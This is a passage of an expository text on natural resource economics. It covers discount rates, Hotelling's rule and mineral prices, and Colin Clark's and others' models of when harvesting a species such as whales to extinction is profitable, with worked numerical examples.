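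They then put both kinds of discounting into a model of the American economy with capital, population growth and technical progress. The planner with the falling rate began by extracting about 9 percent more than the planner with the constant rate, and had less of the resource left for the first four decades but more after that. In the long run, the planner with the falling rate used 3.0 percent of the remaining stock a year, compared with 5.1 percent under the constant rate. The time until the two stocks were equal depended heavily on how fast the rate fell, and ranged from 23 to 106 years in their checks.

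These results hold only if the planner sticks to the original plan. Dugan and Trimborn tied the falling rate to the calendar, so a planner in year 50 discounts the next year at 2 percent. Suppose instead that each new government starts again at 4 percent and draws up its own plan. With η = 1, each government then uses 2 percent of whatever remains, and the stock shrinks as it would under a constant rate of 2 percent. The saving in the table disappears because the lower discount rates that justified it never take effect.

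A discount rate that falls to zero can also leave the planner without a best plan. In the simple model, first-year use falls to zero as η rises to b, which brings back the cake-eating problem. In their larger model, where η and b are both 2, Dugan and Trimborn added a constant 0.1 percent to the falling rate to represent the risk of human extinction.

Fujii (2013), in *Modeling myopia*, studied an owner who plans to be patient from tomorrow but chooses today's extraction with a higher discount rate. He found that an ordinary constant rate describes this owner fairly well if extraction has to end on a fixed date, but not if the owner can choose when to finish. He suggested that expiring extraction permits could be a useful policy for short-sighted owners.

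### How people extract in the laboratory

In these models, owners work out the best plan and follow it. Davin, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in a computer game in *Discounting and extraction behavior in continuous time resource experiments*. Each player controlled a stock of 700 units that refilled by 3.6 units a second, like an aquifer, and could extract up to 50 units a second for five minutes. Extraction became more expensive as the stock fell. To represent an endless future, the program added the value of continuing forever at the player's final extraction rate. The best plan was to start at about 4.9 units a second and slow towards 3.6, which would leave the stock at about 627 units.

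The discount rate was 1 percent a second for all players, and the experimenters varied only how the screen showed gains. One group saw them in values as of the start of the game, the other in values as of the current second. Converting from the first to the second multiplies every total by the same number, about 20 by the end, so the best plan is the same for both groups.

The 70 players who saw current values nevertheless extracted more later in the game. In the last minute they took 4.39 units a second, compared with 3.87 for the other 90 players, and their average stock was 566 units, compared with 647. They earned 79 percent of the best possible payoff on average, and the others earned 83 percent. Fewer than one in five players in either group adjusted their extraction to the stock as the best plan required.

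The discount rate never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether a higher rate would have made people extract faster. It does show that two groups facing the same rate can deplete a stock at different speeds because of how a screen displays their gains. An economist who inferred the players' patience from their extraction would have wrongly concluded that one group was more impatient. The analysis excluded 20 of the original 180 participants because they finished with a loss, which suggested they had misunderstood the game.

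### Have mineral prices followed Hotelling's rule?

Historical mineral prices show little sign of the eventual rise that Hotelling's rule predicts. Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, examined American prices for ten minerals and fuels, including copper, coal, oil and natural gas, with the longest series running from 1870 to 2004. Prices swung widely from year to year, but the average yearly change was not significantly different from zero for any of the ten.

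Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, tested the link between interest rates and resource prices directly, using prices of copper, iron, lead, zinc and oil from 1870 to 1986. Under the simplest version of the rule, with no extraction costs, prices should rise one percentage point faster in a year when the interest rate is one point higher. Schmidt found no significant link for any of the five, and his estimates had the wrong sign. But prices were so erratic that he could not statistically reject the rule either.

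Gaudet's averages have the same weakness. If extraction costs make up 80 percent of the price, a 5 percent annual rise in the rent adds only 1 percent a year to the price. If yearly price changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 135 years of data give the average change only to within about 3.4 points either way, so a rise of 1 percent a year could not be distinguished from no change.

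Falling costs can also make a mineral's price fall while its rent rises. Suppose the price is 100, of which 80 is cost and 20 is rent. If the rent grows by 5 percent a year while better technology cuts the cost by 2 percent a year, the price falls for about seven years and then climbs. If the rent starts at only 1 percent of the price, the price falls for about 53 years. Gaudet accepted that technical progress could explain a long decline but not prices that stay flat forever, because the cost eventually becomes too small for further cuts to offset the rising rent. He also pointed out that mining usually takes the cheapest ore first, so leaving a unit in the ground keeps later costs down. This saving is part of the owner's return, so the rent can grow at less than the interest rate.

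Schmidt put more weight on discoveries. Hotelling assumed that owners know how much ore exists, but known reserves of nearly all the minerals Schmidt studied rose sharply even as consumption grew. Each unexpected discovery lowers the rent, and a series of them can keep prices flat even if owners follow the rule between discoveries. He concluded that the rule was a poor guide for forecasting prices. Gaudet thought that flat prices did not refute the rule, since owners' returns include more than the rise in price. The two views are compatible, because a correct theory of how owners behave can still forecast prices badly when nobody knows what miners will find.

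A failed price test is therefore weak evidence about how discount rates affect the speed of extraction, because the test relies on assumptions about costs, discoveries, demand and interest rates, any of which could be wrong. A successful test would not settle the matter either. The rule concerns the market interest rate, so prices could follow the rule exactly whether owners were very patient or very impatient, provided they could all borrow and lend.

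The flat record raises a problem for the idea that higher rates speed up extraction. If owners came to expect rents to stay flat as well, ore in the ground would earn them nothing, and any owner with a positive discount rate would want to sell as fast as their equipment allowed, whether the rate was 2 percent or 20. Extraction speed would then depend on how much equipment they had bought, and a higher interest rate would lead them to buy less.

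## When is it profitable to harvest a species to extinction?

Unlike ore, whales left in the sea breed, so their owner has a reason to leave some of them alone even if prices never rise. Some economists believed this would keep any stock with a single owner healthy. Crutchfield and Zellner (1962) concluded in *Economic Aspects of the Pacific Halibut Fishery* that a sole owner would never reduce a stock below the MSY level, however high the owner's discount rate. Munro and Sumaila describe their model as the first economic model of a fishery to include time.

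A larger stock can give a higher yearly profit, but an owner can earn more by selling most of it and investing the money. In the earlier fishery example, stocks of 10,000 and 90,000 tonnes both add 720 tonnes a year, so an owner can take the same yearly catch from either. The larger stock is more profitable to fish each year because the fish are easier to find. But reducing the stock from 90,000 to 10,000 tonnes gives the owner 80,000 tonnes to sell. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the money from that sale earns as much each year as 4,000 tonnes of fish would bring in, more than five times the yearly catch.

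In 1971 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed that a sole owner who discounts the future can profit most by keeping a stock below the MSY level. Two years later he showed that the most profitable stock can be zero. *The Development of the Economics of Fisheries* (Mitchell, 1993) traces Clark's work to a claim by the economist Kenneth Boulding and others that economic motives alone would not conserve natural resources.

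### The best stock when catching costs nothing

Suppose an owner has x whales, each whale sells for a fixed price p, and catching one costs almost nothing. Every year the owner catches as many whales as the stock adds, F(x), so the stock stays the same size.

If the owner catches one extra whale now, it brings in p. The stock is then one whale smaller for ever, so the yearly catch falls by F′(x), the own rate of return. The lost income is p·F′(x) a year, which has a present value of p·F′(x)/δ. Catching the extra whale pays if p is larger than that, which means whenever F′(x) is less than δ. The owner keeps reducing the stock until

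F′(x) = δ.

With logistic growth, F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), so the best stock is

x = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

The price cancels out, so the best stock is the same whether a whale sells for 1,000 dollars or 100,000. The same is true if each whale costs a constant amount to catch, as long as that is below the price, because the rent (the price minus the cost) cancels too.

Take a stock of whales with an intrinsic growth rate r of 5 percent and a carrying capacity K of 150,000. The owner's discount rate has these effects:

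| Discount rate | Best stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 1,875 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 1,800 |
| 2% | 45,000 | 1,575 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| 4% | 15,000 | 675 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

At a discount rate of zero, the owner keeps the MSY stock. At any positive rate, the owner reduces the stock below that level, which contradicts Crutchfield and Zellner. The first reductions barely lower the annual catch. At 1 percent, for example, the owner sells 15,000 whales and gives up only 75 a year, because the stock was so crowded that the extra whales added hardly any growth.

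Once δ reaches r, no positive stock satisfies the equation. Even when whales are very scarce, their stock grows by at most 5 percent a year, so an owner who discounts at 5 percent or more gains by selling every whale.

The result depends heavily on r, which biologists have to estimate. If r were 10 percent instead of 5, the same owner would keep 60,000 whales at a discount rate of 2 percent and 30,000 at 6 percent, and would eliminate them only at 10 percent or more. An owner who discounts at 7 percent would keep 22,500 whales if r were 10 percent and none if it were 5 percent.

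### Selling every whale or only some

Popular accounts often compare the profit from killing all the whales at once with that from hunting them indefinitely. A radio script from the University of Houston's *Economics of Environment* describes a hypothetical company that killed every blue whale in 1960 and now earns more in interest than it would have earned by continuing to hunt. The script credits this arithmetic to Hotelling, though his 1931 article was about resources that do not regrow.

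We can make the same comparison for the example above. Suppose the owner has the MSY stock of 75,000 whales, and each whale brings in a rent of 10,000 dollars. Selling them all raises 750 million dollars. Keeping them all and catching 1,875 a year brings in 18.75 million dollars a year for ever. The owner can also sell down to the best stock for their discount rate and live off its growth. The present values, in millions of dollars, are:

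| Discount rate | Keep all 75,000 | Sell all 75,000 | Sell some, keep the best stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,875 | 750 | 1,950 |
| 2% | 938 | 750 | 1,088 |
| 2.5% | 750 | 750 | 938 |
| 3% | 625 | 750 | 850 |
| 4% | 469 | 750 | 769 |
| 5% | 375 | 750 | 750 |

At discount rates above 2.5 percent, killing every whale is worth more than keeping the stock at the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. But below 5 percent, selling some whales and keeping the rest is worth more still. At 3 percent, the owner makes 450 million dollars by selling 45,000 whales, and the future growth of the other 30,000 is worth 400 million. The total is 850 million dollars, compared with 750 million for killing all 75,000.

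Comparing only the two extremes treats every whale as though it earned the average return. The MSY stock adds 1,875 whales a year, so the break-even rate in that comparison is 2.5 percent of the stock. But the return on each whale depends on how many others there are. The return on one more whale is zero when there are 75,000, about 3 percent when there are 30,000, and nearly 5 percent when there are hardly any. The owner is like someone with a savings account that pays 5 percent on the first dollar and gradually less on each further dollar, down to nothing on the last. If another bank offered 3 percent on any amount, that person would move some of the money but not all of it.

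An owner who takes over a depleted stock can even gain by waiting. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, showed that in this kind of model the owner should move to the best stock size as fast as possible. That means catching whales at full capacity if the stock is too large, and catching none until it recovers if it is too small.

Suppose only 10,000 whales remain and the owner discounts at 3 percent. Closing the fishery for 25 years, while the stock grows to 30,000, is worth 189 million dollars today, even though the owner earns nothing during that time. Catching the yearly growth of the 10,000 whales forever is worth 156 million, and killing them all at once is worth 100 million. Clark and his co-authors called such closures "rather extreme". They result from assuming a fixed price, which gives the owner no reason to spread sales over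 time.

### Clark's two papers of 1973

Clark published his extinction result twice in the summer of 1973, as *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* in the *Journal of Political Economy* and as *The Economics of Overexploitation* in *Science*. Earlier studies often assumed that a sole owner wants the largest possible profit each year. If whales are harder to find when there are fewer of them, such an owner keeps more than the MSY stock. Clark thought it more reasonable to assume that the owner maximizes the present value of all profits, which can lead to a much smaller stock.

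Clark's model uses yearly steps instead of continuous time because many animals breed once a year. It also lets the cost of catching an animal rise as the stock shrinks, which the simple rule above leaves out. According to Mitchell, Clark proved that maximizing present value leads to extinction if the price exceeds the cost of catching the last animal and one plus the yearly interest rate exceeds the square of the growth factor of a very small stock. Clark's example was the blue whale, whose growth he put at 10 percent a year. The square of 1.10 is 1.21, so extinction is the most profitable policy at interest rates above 21 percent if the price condition also holds.

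The square reflects two ways a herd can gain value while the owner waits. A herd left alone for a year grows by at most 10 percent. A larger herd may also be cheaper to hunt, which increases the profit on each whale. Clark assumed that the cost of catching an animal falls by less and less as the animals become more common. If even the last whale is worth catching, 10 percent more whales then raises the profit on each one by less than 10 percent. The profit from catching the whole herd therefore grows by less than 21 percent a year. An owner who can earn more than that elsewhere does best to catch every whale now.

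With continuous compounding, the second condition becomes δ > 2r. According to the *Science* article, as quoted in Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive potential.

Clark named two possible economic causes of extinction. One is open access, under which hunters will take the last whale if it sells for more than it costs to catch, even if they are all patient. The other is a sole owner with a high enough discount rate. Private ownership, which many economists recommended as the cure for overfishing, removes the first cause but not the second, because an owner can exclude rivals and still prefer money now.

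Hunters can also drive a species to extinction without killing the last animal. Clark pointed out that they may reduce a population so far that it keeps shrinking after they stop.

Mitchell objected strongly to Clark's assumption of a constant price, arguing that Clark had ignored Hotelling's rule and that allowing prices to rise would give substantially different results. The objection matters for a species whose products have no close substitute, since an owner who expects scarcity to raise the price has a reason to wait. It matters less if buyers can easily switch to another product. With vegetable oil as a substitute, for example, the price of whale oil may hardly rise as whales disappear.

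Mitchell also argued that extinction would not pay at any interest rate if costs rose faster than prices. Clark's first condition covers much of this, because an owner stops hunting once the next whale costs more to catch than it sells for.

Mitchell also points out that Clark did not say whether his interest rate included inflation. Clark's model holds the price of whales constant, so the 21 percent must be a rate after inflation. If inflation raised the price by 8 percent a year, the threshold would be about 31 percent before subtracting inflation. Few investments reliably pay that much, so Clark's blue whale figure by itself does not show that an ordinary company would have wanted to eliminate the species.

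### Does a discount rate above the growth rate always mean extinction?

Many people remember Clark's result as the simpler claim that extinction is profitable whenever the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. Cherfas, a journalist who reported on the International Whaling Commission, did not understand why whalers were destroying their own livelihood until he read Clark's papers. He summarizes the reason as "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea". Struben quotes Clark's condition with the factor of two, but later omits the factor and gives the result as extinction if and only if the discount rate exceeds the maximum growth rate and the price exceeds the cost.

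The simpler claim is correct for the case that opened this section. Munro and Sumaila state that extinction is best once δ exceeds r, provided that catching costs do not depend on the size of the stock and the last animal is worth catching. They add in a footnote that Clark used the stricter condition δ > 2r. He did so because he wanted a result that would hold even if a larger stock made hunting cheaper.

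If a larger stock does make hunting cheaper, the owner of a whale left in the sea gains in two ways, from its offspring and from lower catching costs. Clark and colleagues write the rule for the best stock as

F′(x) − c′(x)·F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ,

where c(x) is the cost of catching one animal from a stock of size x, and c′(x) is the change in that cost when the stock grows by one. Since c′(x) is negative, the second term adds to the owner's return. It measures the stock effect, and it disappears if the cost is the same at every stock size. At a discount rate of zero, the rule gives the stock with the largest sustainable yearly profit, which fisheries economists call the maximum economic yield (MEY) stock. At any higher rate, the best stock is smaller than that.

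Adding costs to the whale example, in which r is 5 percent and K is 150,000, shows how much this matters. Suppose a whale sells for 10,000 dollars, and catching one when x whales are left costs 9,000/(1 + x/10,000) dollars. That is 4,500 dollars when there are 10,000 whales and nearly 9,000 when hardly any are left. The owner discounts at 6 percent, which is above the growth rate, and the last whale still earns a profit of about 1,000 dollars, so the simpler claim implies extinction.

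An owner who starts with a large herd earns the most by keeping about 11,600 whales. At that size, offspring provide a return of about 4.2 percent and cheaper hunting provides another 1.8 percent, which together match the discount rate. The owner catches 535 whales a year at a profit of about 5,800 dollars each, an income with a present value of 52 million dollars. Catching all 11,600 whales would bring in only 47 million, because each whale costs more to catch than the one before.

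If the discount rate is between r and 2r, the growth rate alone is not enough to determine whether extinction is profitable. In this example, keeping some whales is most profitable at 6 percent, but killing them all is most profitable at 8 percent. Above 2r, which is 10 percent here, extinction is most profitable for any costs that fit Clark's assumptions, provided that the last whale is worth catching. For blue whales, the range from r to 2r is 10 to 21 percent a year, which includes many commercial rates of return.

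Struben's computer simulation of the blue whale case also depends on the costs it assumes. The whales survived when the discount rate was 40 or 80 percent of their maximum growth rate, r, and headed for extinction when it equaled r. These runs, which Struben presented as preliminary, used only one set of costs, so they cannot establish that the threshold is always r.

The initial size of the stock can also matter. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied owners whose profit does not rise in proportion to the catch, for example because a large catch lowers the price. They found that a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best plan only if the initial stock is small.

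Some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum viable level. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that if the initial stock of such a species is small enough, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate, however low. The owner gains nothing by leaving alone a stock that cannot recover.

According to Sinn (1982), the economist Vernon Smith concluded that extinction is best if a species' growth potential is low enough. Clark reached a similar result but, as Sinn notes, stressed that it also depends on other conditions.

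### How economists received the result

Clark's two articles caused "something of a sensation", according to Munro and Sumaila, but had little effect on how economists studied fisheries. Most economists regarded the extinction result as a theoretical curiosity with little relevance to managing real fisheries, and kept using Gordon's simpler model. James Quirk and Vernon Smith had already built more advanced fishery models using optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for finding the best path over time. But Munro and Sumaila write that such models were often too complex to interpret.

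This changed after Clark began to work with Gordon Munro, an economist at his university. In 1975 they published an article that added time and a discount rate to the familiar Gordon–Schaefer model. Economists could recognize their rule for the best stock, because it treated fish as an investment that should earn the same return as any other. The editor of a leading economics journal had rejected the article "with scorn" before the recently founded *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* accepted it without much enthusiasm. This account comes from Munro himself, in the history he co-wrote with Sumaila. The article went on to be influential, and Ola Flaaten, the author of a textbook on fisheries economics, called it one of the most quoted papers in the field.

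Clark's *Mathematical Bioeconomics* followed in 1976 and reached a third edition in 2010. He wrote it for biologists as much as for economists. According to *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, Clark showed mathematically in the book that an infinite discount rate gives the same result as open access, as Scott had argued, and that a zero rate gives the largest sustainable yield or profit.

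The result also affected the debate about privatizing fisheries. If a private owner might profit from destroying a stock, privatizing the whole fishery carries a risk that economists had overlooked. Clark still supported some property rights. Mitchell reports that he favoured a limited number of catch permits that fishermen could trade, and thought the state might retire some of them over time.

A government that discounts at a high rate can face the same incentive as a private owner, because Clark's calculation does not depend on who owns the stock. But Munro and Sumaila point out that a government probably has a lower discount rate and can also take into account the value people place on a species' survival even if they never see or use it.

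Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, sort resource-rich countries into three groups by how well they can enforce property rights as world prices change, and name one group "Clark economies" after Clark. Economists still disagree about how often real fisheries meet the conditions for extinction. A 2007 article in *Science* claimed that in practice the most profitable stocks are larger than the MSY level, even at high discount rates, but Clark and his colleagues disputed this.

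## Which conditions make extinction more or less likely to be the profitable choice?

An owner with a positive discount rate would keep the stock at or above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) only if animals are much cheaper to catch when they are plentiful than when they are scarce. The same cost difference can make even a very impatient owner stop before catching the last animal.

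### Catching costs that rise as the stock thins

When an animal sells for p and costs c(x) to catch from a stock of size x, the best stock satisfies the rule that Clark, Clarke and Munro used:

F′(x) − c′(x)·F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ.

The own rate of return plus the stock effect equals the discount rate.

In the Gordon–Schaefer model, a boat's daily catch is proportional to the stock, so the cost per animal doubles when the stock halves. At some size, which we can call the break-even stock, catching an animal costs exactly what it sells for. Write b for the break-even stock as a share of K. With logistic growth, the stock effect is then r·b(K − x)/(x − bK), and the rule becomes a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

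x = (K/4)·[1 + b − δ/r + √((1 + b − δ/r)² + 8bδ/r)].

In the earlier whale examples, r is 5 percent, K is 150,000 and a whale sells for 10,000 dollars. Suppose catching one costs 1,000 dollars when the stock is at K. It then costs 2,000 dollars when 75,000 whales are left and 10,000 dollars, the full price, when 15,000 are left, so b is 10 percent. An owner who discounts at 5 percent keeps 37,500 whales, a quarter of K. At that size, growth provides a return of 2.5 percent, and the saving in catching costs provides the other 2.5 percent. If the cost stayed at 1,000 dollars however few whales were left, the same owner would kill every whale.

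The table gives the best stock as a share of K for three break-even stocks:

| Discount rate (r = 5%) | Break-even at 2% of K | Break-even at 10% of K | Break-even at 40% of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 55% | 70% |
| 2.5% | 28% | 37% | 61% |
| 5% (equal to r) | 11% | 25% | 56% |
| 10% (2r) | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 50% (10r) | 2% | 11% | 42% |
| Infinite | 2% | 10% | 40% |

When the break-even stock is 40 percent of K, the owner keeps at least the MSY stock at any discount rate up to twice the growth rate. When it is 10 percent, the owner keeps that much only at rates below about 0.6 percent a year. Economists who disagree about whether profit protects or threatens fish may be assuming different catching costs.

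An infinitely impatient owner hunts until catching the next whale costs as much as it sells for, and open access leads to the same stock. With a break-even stock of 10 percent, 15,000 whales survive in both cases. But yearly profit falls as the owner becomes more impatient, from 15.2 million dollars at a discount rate of zero to 8.4 million at 5 percent and about 0.6 million at 50 percent.

Clark found that extinction is the best plan when the discount rate is above 2r, but it never is in the Gordon–Schaefer model. The results differ because Clark assumed that even the last animal is worth catching. Under his assumptions, the stock effect never exceeds r. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, the profit per animal falls to zero at the break-even stock. Just above that stock, a small increase in the number of animals multiplies the profit per animal many times over, so the stock effect has no upper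 limit.

### Do the last animals really cost that much?

Vernon Smith's conclusion that a slow-growing species should be driven to extinction came from a 1977 model with different catching costs. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn traced the conclusion to how Smith modeled fishing. Smith assumed that each extra fisherman adds less to the catch than the one before, and that doubling both the fishermen and the fish doubles the catch. If fishing is profitable at some stock size, these assumptions imply that a small enough crew can make a profit however few fish remain.

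Sinn found Smith's assumption a poor description of a fishery. Doubling the fishermen and the fish would exactly double the catch if the ocean also doubled in size. In the same ocean, each fisherman works among denser fish and catches more, so the total catch more than doubles. Sinn instead used Gordon's assumption, in which the catch per fisherman depends only on the stock. The cost of catching a fish then rises without limit as the stock shrinks, so neither a private owner nor a planner should ever fish the stock to extinction.

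He did not regard this as a general proof that species are safe. Gordon's assumption fits scattered fish well, but the Peruvian anchovy gathers in schools, so a crew may still catch plenty when few fish are left. Sinn's formula allows for this by making the catch per fisherman proportional to the stock raised to some power. The power is 1 for scattered fish and near zero for animals that are almost as easy to find when few are left as when there are many.

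We can apply the formula to the whales, with a catching cost of 1,000 dollars at K as before:

| Power | Break-even stock | Break-even stock if the price doubles | Best stock at a 10% discount rate, original price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 24,500 |
| 1/2 | 1,500 | 375 | 3,200 |
| 1/4 | 15 | less than 1 | 37 |

With a power of 1/4, doubling the price removes the last economic protection. When catching costs rise as the stock thins, the price matters at every stock size, and if the price rises because a species has become rare, it can cancel the protection that higher catching costs provide. A herd of 37 whales is in danger from accidents and disease whatever the model implies about profit.

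### Why the starting stock matters

In the previous section's example, each whale cost at most 9,000 dollars to catch, so even the last one earned a profit. At a discount rate of 6 percent, an owner with a large herd kept some alive. At 7 percent, the result depended on how many whales the owner started with.

The combined return on one more whale is 5 percent when hardly any are left. It rises to about 7.4 percent at 2,500 whales because a larger herd is cheaper to hunt, then falls as the herd becomes more crowded. It equals 7 percent at two herd sizes, roughly 1,050 and 5,500. Only the larger is worth aiming for, and a small herd takes a long time to reach it.

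Killing every whale is more profitable than conserving the herd only if there are fewer than about 1,150 whales. With 3,000 whales, closing the hunt for twelve and a half years, until there are 5,500, is worth 6.6 million dollars today, compared with 6.4 million for killing them all. With 300 whales, the closure would last 59 years and be worth about 260,000 dollars, compared with 340,000 for killing them all.

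Cropper, Lee and Pannu also found in 1979 that, when payoffs have diminishing returns, the profitability of extinction can depend on whether the stock starts below a threshold. Cropper added in 1988 that a stock above such a threshold should move towards a steady size, if the model has one. A depleted stock is therefore in more danger from a profit-maximizing owner than a healthy stock of the same species, even if the two owners are equally impatient.

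When payoffs depend only on the catch, diminishing returns slow extinction but don't prevent it if the growth from one more animal is below the discount rate at every stock size. The best plan then leads to extinction from any starting stock, according to earlier work summarized in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996).

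Suppose a planner uses the animals directly and has a discount rate (δ) of 7 percent, while the herd grows by 5 percent a year (r) and is too small to be crowded. The best plan is to use a fixed share of the herd each year, equal to r + (δ − r)/η. With η = 1, that share is 7 percent, so the herd shrinks by 2 percent a year and halves every 35 years. With η = 4, the share is 5.5 percent, and the herd still shrinks but takes 139 years to halve.

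### A minimum viable population

Cropper proved in 1988 that extinction can be profitable at any discount rate if the stock is just above its minimum viable size. Such a stock grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch.

Suppose that a fish stock has a minimum of 1,000 tonnes and that the part above the minimum grows by 5 percent a year. The fishery earns nothing until the stock reaches 11,000 tonnes, when it will be worth 40 million dollars. Selling all the fish today would earn 3 million. A stock that starts 10 tonnes above the minimum takes 138 years to reach 11,000 tonnes. At a discount rate of 2 percent, 40 million dollars in 138 years is worth 2.5 million today, so the owner sells. At 1 percent, it is worth 10 million, so the owner waits.

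Even at a 1 percent discount rate, the owner should sell if the stock starts close enough to the minimum, but in this example that means within about 24 kilograms. The margin is about 15 tonnes at 2 percent and 390 tonnes at 4 percent. Cropper's result holds at every positive discount rate, but a lower rate greatly narrows the range of starting stocks for which extinction is the profitable choice.

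Her result holds even if the cost of catching the last fish is infinite, so the rising costs that protect the stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model can fail to prevent extinction. The owner only has to profit from some of the catch below the minimum viable population, after which the species dies out without further fishing. But if sending out a fleet at all is expensive, fishing below that minimum may never be profitable, in which case the stock is safe.

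This result is a problem for proposals to rescue an overfished stock by giving it to a private owner. Cropper noted that open access may be what brought a stock close to its minimum. A new owner who cares only about profit might then find it best to fish the stock to extinction, even though the same owner would have conserved it had it been healthy.

### Payoffs from the living stock

Olson and Roy studied owners whose yearly payoff depends on the size of the stock as well as on the catch. With yearly compounding, their rule for a steady stock is

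(1 + F′(x))·(1 + s) = 1 + δ,

where s is the extra payoff from having one more animal in the stock, divided by the payoff from catching one more. If s is large enough, the rule can hold even when the discount rate exceeds F′(x) at every stock size.

Olson and Roy showed this with a species that grows slowly when it is scarce. A very small stock grows by 10 percent a year, and the growth from one more animal peaks at 37 percent when the owner leaves 30 percent of the carrying capacity in place. They then computed the best plan at three discount rates.

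At a discount rate of 10 percent, the species never goes extinct, and an owner with few animals stops harvesting until the stock has recovered. At 45 percent, which is higher than the species' maximum growth rate, extinction is the most profitable choice when the stock starts small, and conservation is more profitable when it starts larger. At 47 percent, extinction is most profitable for both small and large stocks, and only stocks of intermediate size survive. The owner of a surviving stock leaves about 38 percent of capacity in place. At that level, one more unit left unharvested grows by 35 percent, and the benefit of a larger stock is worth another 9 percent.

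The danger to large stocks comes from the payoff that Olson and Roy chose. In their example, the larger this year's stock is, the less the owner gains by leaving animals for next year. An owner with a very large stock would leave so few that they would be worth more if harvested now, so it is better to take everything at once. If the payoff instead makes leaving animals more worthwhile as the stock grows, the best plan moves the stock steadily towards a fixed size or extinction, and a stock that starts above a safe level stays above it.

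The numbers are invented, and few owners discount at 45 percent, but the example disproves the claim that a discount rate above a species' growth rate always leads to its extinction. Olson and Roy concluded that extinction may be less of a concern for well-managed resources than economists had assumed.

### What people would pay to keep a species alive

Many people value a species even though they will never see it or use it, which economists call its existence value. Olson and Roy point out that their model can include a direct social payoff from preservation. Write v′(x) for the amount that people would pay each year to have one more animal alive. This gives the owner of a living animal a third source of return:

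F′(x) − c′(x)·F(x)/(p − c(x)) + v′(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ.

Suppose that each whale earns a rent of 10,000 dollars at any stock size (no stock effect) and that the discount rate is 6 percent. If the whales' maximum growth rate r is 5 percent and there is no existence value, the owner kills every whale. If people would pay 200 dollars a year for each living whale, the payments add a return of 2 percent, so the owner keeps 15,000 whales. Those payments total 3 million dollars a year, or one cent each from 300 million people. At 100 dollars per whale, the payments add only 1 percent and the owner keeps none.

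If the discount rate is high enough, extinction is the most profitable choice even with a flat payment per whale. But people probably care more about each whale when few are left. Suppose a 1 percent larger herd is always worth an extra 10,000 dollars a year to them. The best herd is then about 6,900 whales at a discount rate of 6 percent, 665 at 20 percent and 220 at 50 percent. It doesn't reach zero at any finite rate, which is also true when catching costs rise without limit.

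Others may care only that the species survives. Suppose they would pay 1 million dollars a year as long as at least 500 whales remain. Killing a herd of 500 would bring in 5 million dollars, while keeping it alive would bring in the payment plus about 250,000 dollars from the herd's growth each year. Keeping the herd alive is more profitable at any discount rate below about 25 percent.

These payments affect the decision only if they reach whoever decides how many whales to kill. A private whaling company that receives nothing from people who like whales will leave v′(x) out of its calculation, however large v′(x) is. Even a government that counts it will find it hard to estimate, since nobody buys or sells the survival of a species.

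### Good years and bad years

Real stocks don't grow at a steady rate. Suppose a stock grows by 40 percent in a good year and shrinks by 30 percent in a bad one, with each equally likely. Its average growth is 5 percent a year, but after one good year and one bad year it is 2 percent smaller, and after 25 of each it is about 40 percent smaller.

An owner who cares only about average profit and discounts at 4 percent would still leave this stock unharvested, because its average size across all possible futures grows by 5 percent a year. A few lucky futures raise that average, but in most the stock shrinks even though nobody harvests it.

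Random growth also changes the plan of an owner who dislikes uneven income. Economists call this dislike risk aversion, and in the usual model η measures both risk aversion and how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. *On Risk Aversion and the Theory of Optimal Management of Renewable Resources* (Mitra and Roy, 2011) examines a stock that, when small, grows faster than the discount rate even under the worst conditions. Without randomness, the best plan would always keep such a stock well above zero.

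In the paper's numerical example, growth in each period is random, and the best conditions produce twice the stock that the worst do. If a period lasts 25 years, the discount rate is about 5.4 percent a year, and a small stock grows by about 5.5 percent a year even under the worst conditions. If every period were that bad, a planner would hold the stock at about 3 percent of its unharvested size. When better periods are also possible, the paper's formula implies that a planner with η above 5.25 has no safe stock size. Whatever its size, the stock shrinks under the worst conditions, and it eventually falls below any positive level.

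Better prospects can endanger the stock if the planner strongly dislikes uneven consumption. Such a planner expects to be richer if conditions turn out well and wants to consume some of that wealth now, so they take more from the stock today than a planner who was certain of bad conditions. A long run of bad periods can then reduce the stock to almost nothing.

Mitra and Roy proved that this can happen for any constant η above 1, given suitable values of growth and the discount rate, but never for η below 1. They also found a safe stock size for planners who are very averse to risk when consumption is low and much less so when it is high, if the best conditions are good enough. That result holds even for planners who hardly discount. It is still unknown whether a stock that starts below the safe size can recover. Both results come from one growth curve, so the value of 5.25 is no guide to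 real fisheries.

### Planners who always mean to cut back later

In Dugan and Trimborn's model, the planner's discount rate starts at 4 percent and falls with delay. The planner uses 2 percent of an exhaustible stock at first and a smaller share each year after that. With η = 1, the same plan is also best for a living stock that grows in proportion to its size.

Suppose the stock grows by 1 percent a year. The planner intends to use 2 percent at first and 1 percent by year 50, so the stock should fall to 82 percent of its original size and then recover fully by year 126. But if each new government starts again at 4 percent, it uses 2 percent, and the stock shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 100 years, 37 percent remains instead of the planned 91, and the government of the day still expects the recovery to begin in 50 years.

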